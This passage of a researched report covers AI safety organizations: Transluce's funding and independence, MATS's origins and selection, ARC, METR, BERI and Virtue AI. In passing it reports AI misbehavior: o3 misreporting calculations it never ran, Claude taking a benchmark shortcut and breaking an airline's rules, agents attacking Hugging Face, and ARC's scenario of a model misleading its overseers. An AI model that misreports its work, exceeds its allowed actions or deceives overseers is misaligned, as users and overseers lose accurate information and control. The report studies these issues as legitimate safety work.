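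This is worse than an ordinary factual error in one respect, because a user who believes a model has run a calculation has less reason to check the result. The finding also supports the argument for outside testers, since it came from people with no product to launch. But Transluce could test o3 before release only because OpenAI gave it access.

### What came from Berkeley

Steinhardt was working on the idea behind Transluce before the lab existed. In 2023, when he was an assistant professor at Berkeley, Schmidt Sciences made him a fellow for a project to build AI systems that help people understand other AI systems. Transluce's founding letter describes the same aim.

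Some of the methods also go back to his Berkeley research. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), Ruiqi Zhong, Steinhardt and two Berkeley colleagues had a language model read samples from two collections of text and suggest how they differed. A second model checked the suggestions against more of the text. Docent applies a similar approach to agents' transcripts. Meng and colleagues also cite *VibeCheck*, a later paper Steinhardt co-wrote about qualitative differences between language models.

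The link is more direct for concept decoders. Steinhardt developed LatentQA, a 2024 method for answering questions about a model's activations, with Alexander Pan and Lijie Chen at Berkeley. Huang and colleagues took the design of their decoder from LatentQA and added the short list of concepts and the training on web text. Steinhardt also co-wrote a 2023 paper on the "tuned lens", which FAR.AI lists among its publications. The tuned lens turns the activity in each layer of a model into a prediction of the next token, whereas a concept decoder can answer in sentences.

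Transluce's research combines programs from Berkeley and MIT, and much of the work on neurons came from MIT. Schwettmann worked there on software that describes individual neurons in words, and on AI agents that run experiments on parts of a model. In its appeal for donations, Transluce credits her with the first large-scale use of such agents.

There is less evidence that Steinhardt's students moved with him. The investigator paper has seven authors, and only Steinhardt lists Berkeley. Three list Stanford, including Percy Liang, who was Steinhardt's doctoral adviser and also advises Transluce. The concept decoder paper has five authors, who all list only Transluce. Affiliations don't show where people trained, so some of the staff may have come through Berkeley, but these papers suggest that Transluce drew more on his group's ideas than on its members.

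Steinhardt still had both jobs in July 2026, according to the Hertz Foundation. MATS called him an assistant professor around then, but the Singapore Conference on AI had already listed him as an associate professor in April 2025, so the MATS biography is probably out of date. His Berkeley research group is evidence that the professorship is more than a title, but none of these biographies mentions leave, current courses or new doctoral students, so they don't show how he divides his time. He and Schwettmann also mentor MATS fellows, who can work with him without enrolling at Berkeley.

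### Money and independence

Around the end of 2025, Transluce set a fundraising target of $11 million for the year, including $2 million through the grants site Manifund. It planned to spend about 60% on expanding its existing research, with more engineers and ten times as much computing power. The rest would go to evaluating new models and urgent risks (15%), governance (10%), new research (10%) and overhead (5%).

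Transluce also earns revenue, which made up about 20% of its funding at the time of the appeal, and hopes to build this into a sustainable business. Its potential customers include the companies whose models it studies. By then, more than 25 organizations had used Docent, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the tool had contributed to the safety analysis of Claude 4 before the model's release.

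Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that it received no revenue from AI developers as organizations in 2025 and had never done a paid evaluation. Its earned income must have come from other sources, possibly including the European Commission's AI Office, for which it is a contractor.

The policy allows Transluce to take developers' money in future, including payment for evaluations. Transluce must then disclose the share of its revenue that came from developers and identify each paid evaluation, and no funder may have editorial control. These rules let readers take the payment into account when they judge a report. They don't remove the commercial pressure on evaluators, because a company unhappy with one evaluator can hire another next time.

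Donations are a larger concern now. In 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. FAR.AI limits its income from developers to 10%, although that limit applies to companies, not their staff. The gifts to Transluce were unrestricted, so the donors can't direct its research. But they can stop giving, and many probably own shares that could lose value because of a damaging report.

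Transluce showed with its o3 findings that it will criticize OpenAI, whose employees have donated to it. A comparable finding about Anthropic would be a stronger test of that willingness, because Anthropic's employees gave about five times as much. The problems with Claude in the Docent report were milder than those with o3. Besides the shortcut on Cybench, Claude broke an airline's rules in a customer service test by offering a $100 voucher, in one case to a man whose wife had died.

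Transluce has also tried to set rules for the whole field. According to its *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for access, transparency and independence, and it requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce helped write the standard and designed its own policy to meet this requirement. In September 2026 the forum published an open letter, with more than 200 signers, that called on all frontier AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them.

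Other ways of paying evaluators have their own problems. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. Evaluators would then depend less on the company they were testing, but they would still depend on the industry. Philanthropy is not fully separate from the industry either. Redwood Research, which investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Stan reports that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies going public.

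## How did a Stanford initiative become the independent MATS program?

MATS began in late 2021 as a trial with one mentor. Two organizers from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran it with money from Open Philanthropy. The next round met in Berkeley. MATS has been an independent charity since 2024. It now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round, and says that about 80% of its former fellows work in AI safety.

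### SERI before MATS

Stephen Luby, a specialist in infectious disease, came up with the idea for the course that led to SERI. He told Stanford News (2020) that a leading university, which trains future leaders, should have a class that took such threats seriously. Luby wrote to Paul Edwards, who had studied the role of computers in nuclear war and then spent 30 years on climate change. Edwards had never met him but said yes immediately, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020).

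They first taught the class in spring 2019, covering nuclear war, climate change, plague and uncontrollable AI. It had about 100 students in its second year. The class led to a new degree track on catastrophic risks, which The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* describes as broad enough to include a large Bay Area earthquake.

The level of interest surprised Luby. Open Philanthropy then contacted him, as did someone from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Those conversations led to SERI, which launched in May 2020 under Stanford's institute for international studies, with the local effective altruism community as one of its partners.

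SERI's early plans included $7,500 stipends for undergraduates to do summer research. Students had to find their own mentor and write a proposal, and Open Philanthropy would pay for 10 to 20 projects. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the president of Stanford's effective altruism group, helped design the program. He told The Stanford Daily that scores of detailed applications had come in and that climate change was the most common subject.

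SERI soon added a ten-week summer fellowship with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, and held a conference in April 2021 that brought in Stuart Russell from Berkeley. Open Philanthropy made its $1.5 million grant in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. By June 2022, SERI had also received $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum.

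SERI depended on outside grants and gifts even to support the work of Edwards, one of its two directors, who had no tenured post at Stanford. In its appeal for SERI, Founders Pledge suggested that donors give $100,000 a year toward his salary and about the same for a postdoctoral researcher.

### A trial with one mentor

Oliver Zhang, who later co-founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and Victor Warlop had both worked on SERI's hackathons and summer research programs. In autumn 2021 they started the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, or SERI MATS. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher then at MIRI, did all the mentoring.

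The organizers asked the discussion leaders of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course that began in Cambridge, to suggest promising participants, then interviewed the people they suggested. There was no open call for applicants. Those selected did a six-week paid trial at ten hours a week. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each chose a piece of existing research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, to explain more clearly and extend. The program published about 10 to 15 of these "distillations" in December 2021 and invited readers to comment.

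Hubinger used the distillations to decide who could continue. The scholars he chose would spend two months working alone or in teams on a problem from his list. The organizers hoped to repeat the program with more mentors if the research was good. They wanted to help people who had finished a reading group but had no obvious way to start research.

The program focused on alignment theory, the study of how advanced AI could go wrong, which relies more on argument and mathematics than on experiments with existing models. Theory suited a small trial because a scholar needed a reading list and a mentor but little computing power. The test was closer to a seminar paper than to the benchmark work Dan Hendrycks did as a student. It measured whether someone could understand and explain a difficult argument, but not whether they could build an experiment.

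SERI's summer program and MATS both paid young people to work with a mentor. In SERI's program, a Stanford undergraduate had to have an idea and find someone to supervise it, whereas MATS started with a mentor who had a list of problems and then looked for people to work on them. This made MATS easier to expand, since each new mentor brought a new set of projects.

### How MATS left Stanford

Open Philanthropy's grants for the early rounds went to other organizations that worked with SERI on the program, not to Stanford.

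| Part of the program | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First round, 2021 | BERI | $195,000 |
| Second round, 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 |
| Third round | BERI | $2,047,268 |
| Third round | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 |
| London program, two grants | Conjecture | $702,380 |

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) already handled money and hiring for academic groups, so Open Philanthropy could pay for the trial without creating a new organization. Open Philanthropy gave BERI about ten times as much for the third round as for the first, and also supported the work through the nonprofit AI Safety Support. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records funding to Conjecture, an AI company in London, for a British extension.

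The program left the Stanford area in its second round. The call for applicants, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, described four weeks of online reading and discussion, followed by a two-week "research sprint" in which scholars and mentors would try working together. Scholars who did well would then spend eight weeks in Berkeley, from late July to mid-September. Each mentor wrote their own questions for applicants.

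The organizers paid for housing and office space in Berkeley and planned for international participants to enter the country on B1 visas, which are for short business visits. Students who enroll at an American university normally need a student visa. MATS was therefore already operating as a professional program outside Stanford, although it still had SERI in its name.

The leadership changed in 2022, the year Kidd says he finished his doctorate and became co-director of SERI MATS. In October, *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) invited applications for the next winter. Warlop signed it, but Zhang, one of the two original organizers, was no longer a signer. MATS now credits only Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith as co-founders, so it uses "co-founder" for the people who built the independent organization, not those who ran the trial.

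The name changed more gradually. The call for summer 2023 still referred to SERI, but by June 2024 Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* described the "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" program. The ampersand reflected a broader subject, since alignment work no longer had to be theoretical. MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

The MATS corporation probably existed on paper by the end of 2023 and began operating early the next year. MATS says that BERI sponsored it until 2024, but it also lists a Form 990-N for 2023, a federal tax notice that small charities file when they take in little or no money. The first donation on its list is $1,000 from BERI on 29 January 2024, followed four days later by $499,000. In June 2024 Open Philanthropy awarded $3.4 million directly to MATS Research.

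### What Stanford contributed

Stanford's main contribution was SERI, which gave Zhang and Warlop experience running research programs and a respected name for their trial. Founders Pledge listed credibility and access to talented people among SERI's advantages from being at Stanford. Without that name, two unknown organizers would probably have found it harder to attract scholars and funding.

Stanford did not provide the money or the research expertise. The mentors for winter 2022 included Andrew Critch, Hendrycks, Owain Evans and MIRI's Nate Soares, but no Stanford professors. Luby and Edwards were experts on disease and climate and could not have supervised work on AI alignment. The program was open to people who were not Stanford students, and it did not lead to a Stanford degree.

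MATS is a different kind of spinout from CAIS or FAR.AI, whose founders continued research they had started with Berkeley advisers. MATS took a program and some experienced organizers from Stanford but found its research ideas elsewhere. According to MATS, its current board includes the head of Redwood Research and an AI program director from the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, but no Stanford academic.

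SERI itself continues at Stanford, where the Luby Lab lists it as a partner.

### The program in 2026

MATS now runs three rounds a year. The autumn 2026 fellowship lasts ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, mostly in Berkeley and London. Fellows receive $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. They also have $8,000 a month for computing, or about $18,000 over the program. The computing budget in the twelve-week summer round was $12,000.

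About three-quarters of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months. The extension matters because ten weeks is often too short to finish and publish a study. A year is closer to the time a doctoral student might spend on one or two papers.

Theory is now only one of seven tracks. The others are empirical research, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. The last two were new in autumn 2026. The founding and field-building track is for people who want to start or run an organization rather than do research.

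As MATS has grown, the number of mentors per scholar has risen. In the winter of 2023–24, 20 mentors worked with 63 scholars, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. A year later, about 40 mentors worked with about 80 scholars. MATS reports that 87 people offered to mentor in that later round and asked for 223 scholars in total. An independent advisory board helped choose the mentors, and MATS reduced the share of interpretability research in favor of evaluations and methods of overseeing and controlling AI.

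Each fellow also has a research manager, who helps with planning, writing and career decisions. At a university, a doctoral adviser usually does the jobs of both mentor and research manager. MATS has hired research managers from a wide range of backgrounds, including a former American diplomat, an insurance actuary and a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team. They can support busy mentors at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, though many of them could not do the mentors' job.

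Admission is now highly competitive. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. It also replaced the separate reviews by each mentor with a central process, which MATS describes in three stages:

1. Applicants describe their experience and motivation and choose their tracks. A language model removes those who clearly fall below a minimum standard.
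2. A language model scores the remaining applications against written criteria. In the empirical track, the score determines who continues, and about 600 people reached the next stage.
3. Applicants choose particular mentors, who rank them. MATS then makes offers to those at the top of the lists.

For the empirical track, the score is

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

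Machine-learning engineering makes up half of the technical score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. In the total score, machine-learning engineering counts for 17.5% and mathematics for only 7%. MATS leaves the research score unchanged if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the chosen projects, but multiplies it by 0.85 if the experience is in a neighboring area and by 0.6 if it is in a distant one.

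Suppose two applicants both score 80 out of 100 on everything, but one has directly relevant experience and the other comes from a distant field. The first gets a total of 80, while the second gets 64 because the multiplier cuts their research score to 48. MATS says it wants people whom traditional career paths overlook, including technical researchers who have never worked in machine learning. These applicants can still compete under the formula, but they need much higher scores elsewhere.

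This growth has made MATS expensive to run. MATS lists cash donations totaling about $6.2 million in 2024 and $20.9 million in 2025. About 96% of the 2025 total came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, which fund grants together, so MATS appears to depend more heavily on one source than FAR.AI or Transluce does. AI companies have mostly donated access to their models, including access worth an estimated $120,000 from OpenAI and $100,000 from Google. Their larger contribution is probably the time their employees spend mentoring.

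### What happened to the fellows

By early 2026 MATS had trained 446 fellows. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* gives the same number in its introduction to an interview with Kidd. MATS says these fellows have helped write more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations. It also says about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded a startup in the field.

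These results are good if accurate, but MATS has only partial survey data on its alumni. A 2024 survey received 72 replies, a 46% response rate, and the next, in the third quarter of 2025, received 123. MATS warns that the people who chose to answer the 2025 survey were much more likely to be engaged and successful.

The 2025 results are more useful on publications than on jobs. Among 106 respondents from the fourth round onward, a little under two-thirds had published something after MATS, and a third had a paper at a leading conference. The rates were lower for the most recent fellows, who had had less time to publish.

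The survey's employment results are too inconsistent to confirm the 80% claim. The table of results by round implies that 95% of respondents were at AI safety organizations and 81% at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. At least three-quarters of respondents would then have to be in both categories. Some safety researchers at Anthropic might reasonably count twice, but it is hard to believe that so many respondents did. The accompanying summary gives a lower range for safety organizations, from 50% to somewhat over 80% depending on the round.

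Respondents could also say how MATS had helped them, and they most often named better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS concludes that connections and credentials matter more than skills, but this is true only if the last three answers are added together. MATS has also interviewed employers about what they look for, which is a useful check on its alumni's beliefs.

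### How much could non-response change the 80%?

Former fellows who have left AI safety probably have less reason to answer a survey from MATS. If so, a figure based on replies alone will be too high. The share of all alumni who work in safety is

r × p + (1 − r) × q

where r is the response rate, p the share of respondents who work in safety and q the share of non-respondents who do. The survey gives p but not q, so the result depends on a guess about people who didn't reply.

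Suppose p is 80%. With the 2024 response rate, r is 46%. MATS does not give a response rate for 2025, but 123 replies would be about 28% if it contacted all 446 fellows, and a higher percentage if it contacted fewer.

| Share of non-respondents in safety work | Overall share if 46% replied | Overall share if 28% replied |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 64% | 58% |
| 25% | 50% | 40% |
| 0% | 37% | 22% |

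The last row is the worst case and is very unlikely, because some people who work in safety are too busy to fill in a survey. A rate between 60% and 80% seems more plausible. That would still be high for a short training program, but it would mean MATS's headline figure overstated its success.

MATS may also have looked up where alumni work, without relying on their replies. It keeps longer-term career records, which it has used to claim that alumni in safety jobs outnumber those improving AI capabilities by eight to one. If the 80% comes mainly from such records, missing replies matter less, and the main uncertainty is how MATS decides what counts as a safety job. This can be hard to judge at a frontier lab, where the same research might make a model both safer and more useful.

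Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it doesn't show how many people MATS brought into the field. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 24% of that round's scholars said that without MATS they might have done independent alignment research with no mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment. Scholars could choose more than one answer, but the replies suggest that MATS changed the direction of some careers and gave others better support for work they might have done anyway. Some alumni also go on to doctorates, so MATS doesn't always replace university study.

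Kidd argues that the usual alternative to MATS is worse than critics assume. Without it, he writes, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a city with many safety organizations and hope that a possible mentor answered their emails. He adds that many rejected applicants are already capable researchers or engineers who can't find anything better. This is a good argument that the program meets a real demand, but the people MATS accepts are presumably stronger still and may have done well anyway. Comparing accepted fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help settle this, and Kidd accepts that an independent analysis would be better than one by MATS.

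### Organizations that alumni founded

If 10% of 446 fellows have co-founded a startup, that is about 45 people. The number of organizations is probably smaller, since some fellows may have met at MATS and started one together. The organizations include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and Timaeus, which studies how models develop their abilities during training. Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs also have founders from MATS.

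Apollo is the strongest example of an organization that exists because of the program. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has said that Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS. He is a MATS mentor, and MATS uses the remark in its advertising, but he is better placed than most to know how Apollo began.

Some of these people have since returned to MATS. Thomas Larsen took part in two rounds of the program, worked at MIRI and then founded the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong safety laws. A later leader of that group now helps MATS fellows with policy research, and the former chief scientist of Leap Labs is a research manager in the London office, according to MATS.

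## What other forms have such organizations taken?

People with ties to Berkeley and Stanford have also set up a theory group, a support service for university labs and a security company. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works mainly through mathematics and argument. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) hires people and buys equipment for researchers who stay at their universities. Virtue AI sells security software to businesses. In June 2026 three of its four founders left for Meta, which let them go a few months later.

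### A theory group

Paul Christiano founded ARC, a nonprofit in the city of Berkeley, in 2021. His Berkeley doctorate was in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a system can learn reliably from examples, according to his website. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. His work at OpenAI probably influenced ARC's research questions more than his time at the university did.

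ARC was looking for methods that would keep working however large models became and whatever went on inside them. Tests of existing models can't establish that, so its researchers worked mostly on paper:

1. They propose an algorithm for training a model to behave as intended.
2. They search for a counterexample, a plausible story about how the training could go in which the algorithm fails.
3. They revise the algorithm to deal with the counterexample, or drop it and start again.

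The story doesn't have to be likely. If nobody can rule it out, the algorithm fails.

ARC's first report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), applied this method to the problem of extracting information that a model holds internally. In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and its operators choose a plan whose predicted video shows the diamond in place. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, even if the system's internal calculations represented the theft.

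The operators could train a second network, the "reporter", to read those calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases where they already know the answer. The counterexample is that the reporter might learn to translate what the first system represents, or it might learn to work out what a person watching the video would believe. Both strategies give the same answers throughout training. They differ only when the video misleads the person, which is when the operators most need an accurate answer.

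One possible revision is to favor simple reporters, since imitating a human observer seems complicated, but this could select the wrong reporter. The first system might represent the world very differently from how humans do, perhaps as particles with no concept of a diamond, and translating that could be even more complicated than imitating a person. The report considers a series of such proposals and finds a counterexample to each.

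This method can lead researchers to reject ideas that would work well in practice, because a counterexample shows only that failure is possible. But it can also reveal a problem years before anyone builds a model that would have it. FAR.AI's experiments with lie detectors later produced a related failure in real models and measured how often it happened, which a counterexample alone can't show.

### How ARC's evaluation team became METR

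ARC also had a team called ARC Evals, led by Beth Barnes, that tested existing models. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the team examined whether an early version could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help, and found that it could not do so effectively.

The team then left ARC and became METR. Barnes led the new organization while Christiano stayed at ARC, according to Longterm Wiki's *Paul Christiano at ARC Evaluations (Head of ARC / Advisor)*. He declined to be a board member or adviser because of his new job at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

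The split made sense because evaluators depend on access to companies' unreleased models and need many engineers to build and run tests, while ARC's theorists needed neither. At the start of 2022 there were only two theorists, Christiano and Mark Xu.

Christiano's government work was closer to METR's than to ARC's. NIST, the federal standards agency, houses the U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes his job there as designing and running tests of frontier models for abilities that could threaten national security. He was the institute's head of safety from 2024 to 2026 and is still an adviser, but his main job is now leading ARC, according to Christiano and Wiblin's introduction to his recent lectures.

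He has also joined the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI and the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. As a government adviser, he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. These roles would be a serious conflict of interest for someone running METR, which publishes judgments of companies' models, but they matter less at ARC, whose research doesn't rank or approve products.

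### What ARC works on now

ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which predict a network's behavior from its internal workings. Researchers can easily count how many of a thousand math problems a model solves, but nobody can currently predict that number by analyzing the network without running it. In physics, by contrast, someone who notices that simulated billiard balls tend to gather on one side of a table can usually work out why.

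Under ARC's plan, researchers would first find an explanation for why a model does well in training, then use it to predict how the model will behave in new situations. For example, the explanation might show that the model answers truthfully only when it infers that it is in training. Finally, researchers would change the training to penalize the predicted failure before it happens.

The plan depends on two assumptions. The first, which Christiano considers very likely, is that every regular pattern in a network's behavior has an explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Training is an automatic search for numbers that make a model perform well, and ARC hopes a similar search can find explanations.

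He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. As an illustration, he suggests that ARC's next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. These numbers are guesses, but he is unusually frank for the head of an organization that is recruiting. He also thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within a year if the approach is wrong.

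The case for ARC depends heavily on how well other methods will work. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and sees ARC as a backup. Some critics think he overestimates these methods, because developers already fail to make today's models behave as intended. If they are right, a backup is more valuable, but ARC's is no more likely to work.

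### Support for labs that stay on campus

Andrew Critch founded BERI, and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. An undated copy of Critch's website on the Longterm Wiki lists him as BERI's volunteer president, working about an hour a month, and as a research scientist at CHAI, Stuart Russell's center, working about a day a week.

University groups apply to BERI for free help. When Open Philanthropy gave BERI $70,000 to take on more groups in 2024, it described the help as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels", according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

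Suppose a professor needs a programmer for four months to finish an experiment before a conference deadline. A university typically has to define the job, fit it to a pay scale, advertise it and get approval from several offices, and the deadline may pass before anyone starts. BERI can contract the programmer to work with the lab. It can also pay for computing time or a visitor's travel without going through the university's purchasing system. Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), a page about one of BERI's first grants, lists speed and the freedom to work with several institutions as benefits of BERI's independence.

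The university's rules are supposed to make hiring fair, prevent conflicts of interest and show how a lab spends its money. When an outside charity does the hiring, the university has less control over who works in its labs, and donors may have more. Critch worked at CHAI, one of the groups that BERI helped, so he had a stake in both organizations.

Unlike a spinout such as the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), BERI lets researchers stay at their university. Professors keep teaching, doctoral students stay enrolled, and the lab gets extra help. But BERI can't create faculty posts or award degrees, and its help lasts only as long as donors pay for it.

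The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) now works well beyond Berkeley. An earlier $150,000 grant from Open Philanthropy was meant to help it find new partners besides CHAI. BERI says it has now supported more than 105 groups and projects, including university labs, fellowships and policy initiatives. It also handled much of the money for the early rounds of MATS.

### A security company

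Bo Li, Dawn Song, Carlos Guestrin and Sanmi Koyejo founded Virtue AI in 2024. Song, a Berkeley professor, had been one of Dan Hendrycks's doctoral advisers. Guestrin and Koyejo are at Stanford, and Li came from the University of Illinois. *Virtue AI*, a page by the investor Lightspeed, lists Li as chief executive, Guestrin as chief scientist, Koyejo as chief responsible AI officer and Song as a board director.

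Virtue AI said in its 2025 funding announcement that its technology built directly on its founders' research, including an award-winning paper on weaknesses in large AI models. The company's academic roots are spread across several universities rather than a single lab.

The company launched with three products:

- **VirtueRed** attacks a customer's AI system automatically to find weaknesses, such as private data it can be tricked into revealing. At launch it covered more than 320 categories of risk.
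- **VirtueGuard** checks text, images, audio, video and code while a system is running and blocks anything that breaks the customer's rules.
- **VirtueAgent** interprets company policies and regulations and applies them to AI agents.

Virtue AI claimed that VirtueGuard was more than 30 times faster than the alternatives and performed 40–50% better. The company didn't name the competing products or the test in its announcement, so these figures are mainly marketing and offer little evidence of how well VirtueGuard works.

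The founders were responding to failures that had already cost companies money. In one case, an Air Canada chatbot told a customer about a nonexistent bereavement discount, which the airline was then legally obliged to honor, according to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025). This kind of failure differs greatly from ARC's concern, systems that escape human control, although both involve AI that misleads people.

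The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Walden Catalyst led the $30 million investment. The other backers included Prosperity7, Osage University Partners and Chris Ré, a Stanford computer scientist. Virtue AI had 20 staff at the time and planned to have about 50 by the end of the year. Its customers included Uber, the workplace software company Glean and several frontier labs. Virtue AI later worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST, according to *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026).

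### The move to Meta

Meta was a Virtue AI customer before it hired the founders, according to *为什么是 Virtue AI？* by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. Meta was developing personal agents that could read a user's email or run commands, and Virtue AI's team had experience securing such systems. In June 2026, Li, Song, Koyejo and some of their staff joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Axios did not name Guestrin among them.

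On 2 October Meta confirmed that it was letting the group go. Its spokesperson told Gold that the arrangement hadn't worked out as planned and blamed clashing work styles. That explanation could cover anything from a dispute over office hours to a disagreement about safety, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong.

The setback may have hurt the founders less because they held university posts. Song was still a Berkeley professor when she joined Meta as a vice president of AI research, according to *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, a report by the Chinese AI news site 机器之心. Her Berkeley team had released a benchmark for AI agents about two weeks earlier. Stanford RegLab's *Sanmi Koyejo* describes Koyejo as both an assistant professor and a Virtue AI co-founder, and the team page of his lab, Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, lists six postdoctoral researchers and 16 doctoral students. It is unclear whether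 either took leave from their university to join Meta, or how much time they had left for their students.

### What investors and donors ask for

Investors want evidence that other people will pay for the work. Walden Catalyst's *Why We Invested in Virtue AI* cites a gap in the market, the founders' reputations, a product that covers several needs and early customers such as Uber and Glean. Those customers are useful evidence of demand, but Lightspeed, another investor in Virtue AI, had also invested in Glean and Anthropic. A company's first sales can come through an investor's network, so some of them are weak evidence of how it would do on the open market.

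Paying customers can improve safety work by making researchers deal with practical problems. According to 雷峰网, a bank's head of security cares less about benchmark scores than about whether an AI system is safe to deploy. Virtue AI therefore measures how many attacks it blocks, how often it raises false alarms, how much it slows a system down and whether it leaves records for an auditor. The false alarm rate matters because a safeguard that blocked every request would stop every attack, but banks would not keep paying for it.

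But customers mostly pay to prevent harm to themselves. A bank could lose money and face action from regulators if its chatbot leaked account details. It has much less reason to fund ARC's research, because everyone would share the benefits, which might never arrive. Frontier labs and governments have broader reasons to buy safety work, but even they usually want to know about a particular model they are about to release or approve.

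Donors can pay for work that has no customers. Open Philanthropy made its grants to BERI to reduce potential risks from advanced AI, and expected no financial return. A donor can also back a project with a 10% chance of success if success would matter enough. But it is hard to know whether the money is well spent. Professors have little reason to turn down BERI's free services, so their demand doesn't show how much the help is worth. With no customers to lose, ARC could work for years on an elegant theory that never applies to a real model.

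Donations also tend to come from fewer sources. BERI had received at least $12 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum, more than $7 million of it from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Virtue AI raised about $30 million from a wider group of backers in a single announcement.

Investors eventually need a return, usually from selling their shares, whereas a charity has no shares to sell. Before joining Meta, Virtue AI's team discussed whether they would keep their research freedom and what they owed their existing customers, according to 雷峰網. Neither Meta nor Virtue AI disclosed the terms, so what the investors received isn't known. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops For Fourth Session* reported that it was unclear whether Virtue AI would continue independently. Nonprofits also lose founders to large companies. Two of FAR.AI's first leaders left separately for AI developers, while Adam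 Gleave stayed to run the institute.

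## How did academic machine-learning training shape their research style?

In their published work, CAIS, FAR.AI and Transluce look a lot like academic machine-learning labs in most of the ways that are easy to check: the problems they choose, the evidence they accept, where they publish, whether they release code and data, and whether university staff are among their authors. Their founders learned to work this way as doctoral students or researchers, but groups with other backgrounds have produced similar research, so the training may not be the reason.

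### What a doctorate teaches

A doctoral student in machine learning usually starts with a task that has a score. The student runs a simple method, called a baseline, to see what score is easy to get, and then tries to beat it under the same conditions. If the new method has several parts, the student runs ablations, removing one part at a time to see how much each contributes. Transluce ran an ablation on its investigator agents by leaving out the later training steps.

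*Benchmarking & Evaluation*, a set of course slides, covers these habits and a flaw in how models are usually tested. Researchers usually train and test a model on the same kind of data, but people then use it on other kinds. Hendrycks designed ImageNet-C, a benchmark of degraded photographs, to expose that flaw.

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at a few large conferences with fixed deadlines and anonymous reviewers. The deadlines favor projects that a small team can finish in less than a year. Researchers usually post a draft online months before the conference publishes it.

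Machine-learning students learned to beat benchmarks but rarely made them. Joaquin Vanschoren of TU Eindhoven, explaining why the NeurIPS conference needed a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, counted 1,903 accepted papers in 2021, of which four introduced datasets and ten introduced benchmarks, together less than 1%. Academic training therefore explains Hendrycks's respect for a clear score better than it explains his habit of inventing new benchmarks.

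### Pragmatic AI Safety

Hendrycks defended the academic approach in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts written with Thomas Woodside, a Yale undergraduate on leave who became CAIS's first employee. They argued that older safety research relied on mathematics and theory about future systems and had made little progress, while machine-learning researchers had made great advances in protein folding, poker and image generation despite the faults of their conferences. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to give these researchers safety problems in a form they could solve.

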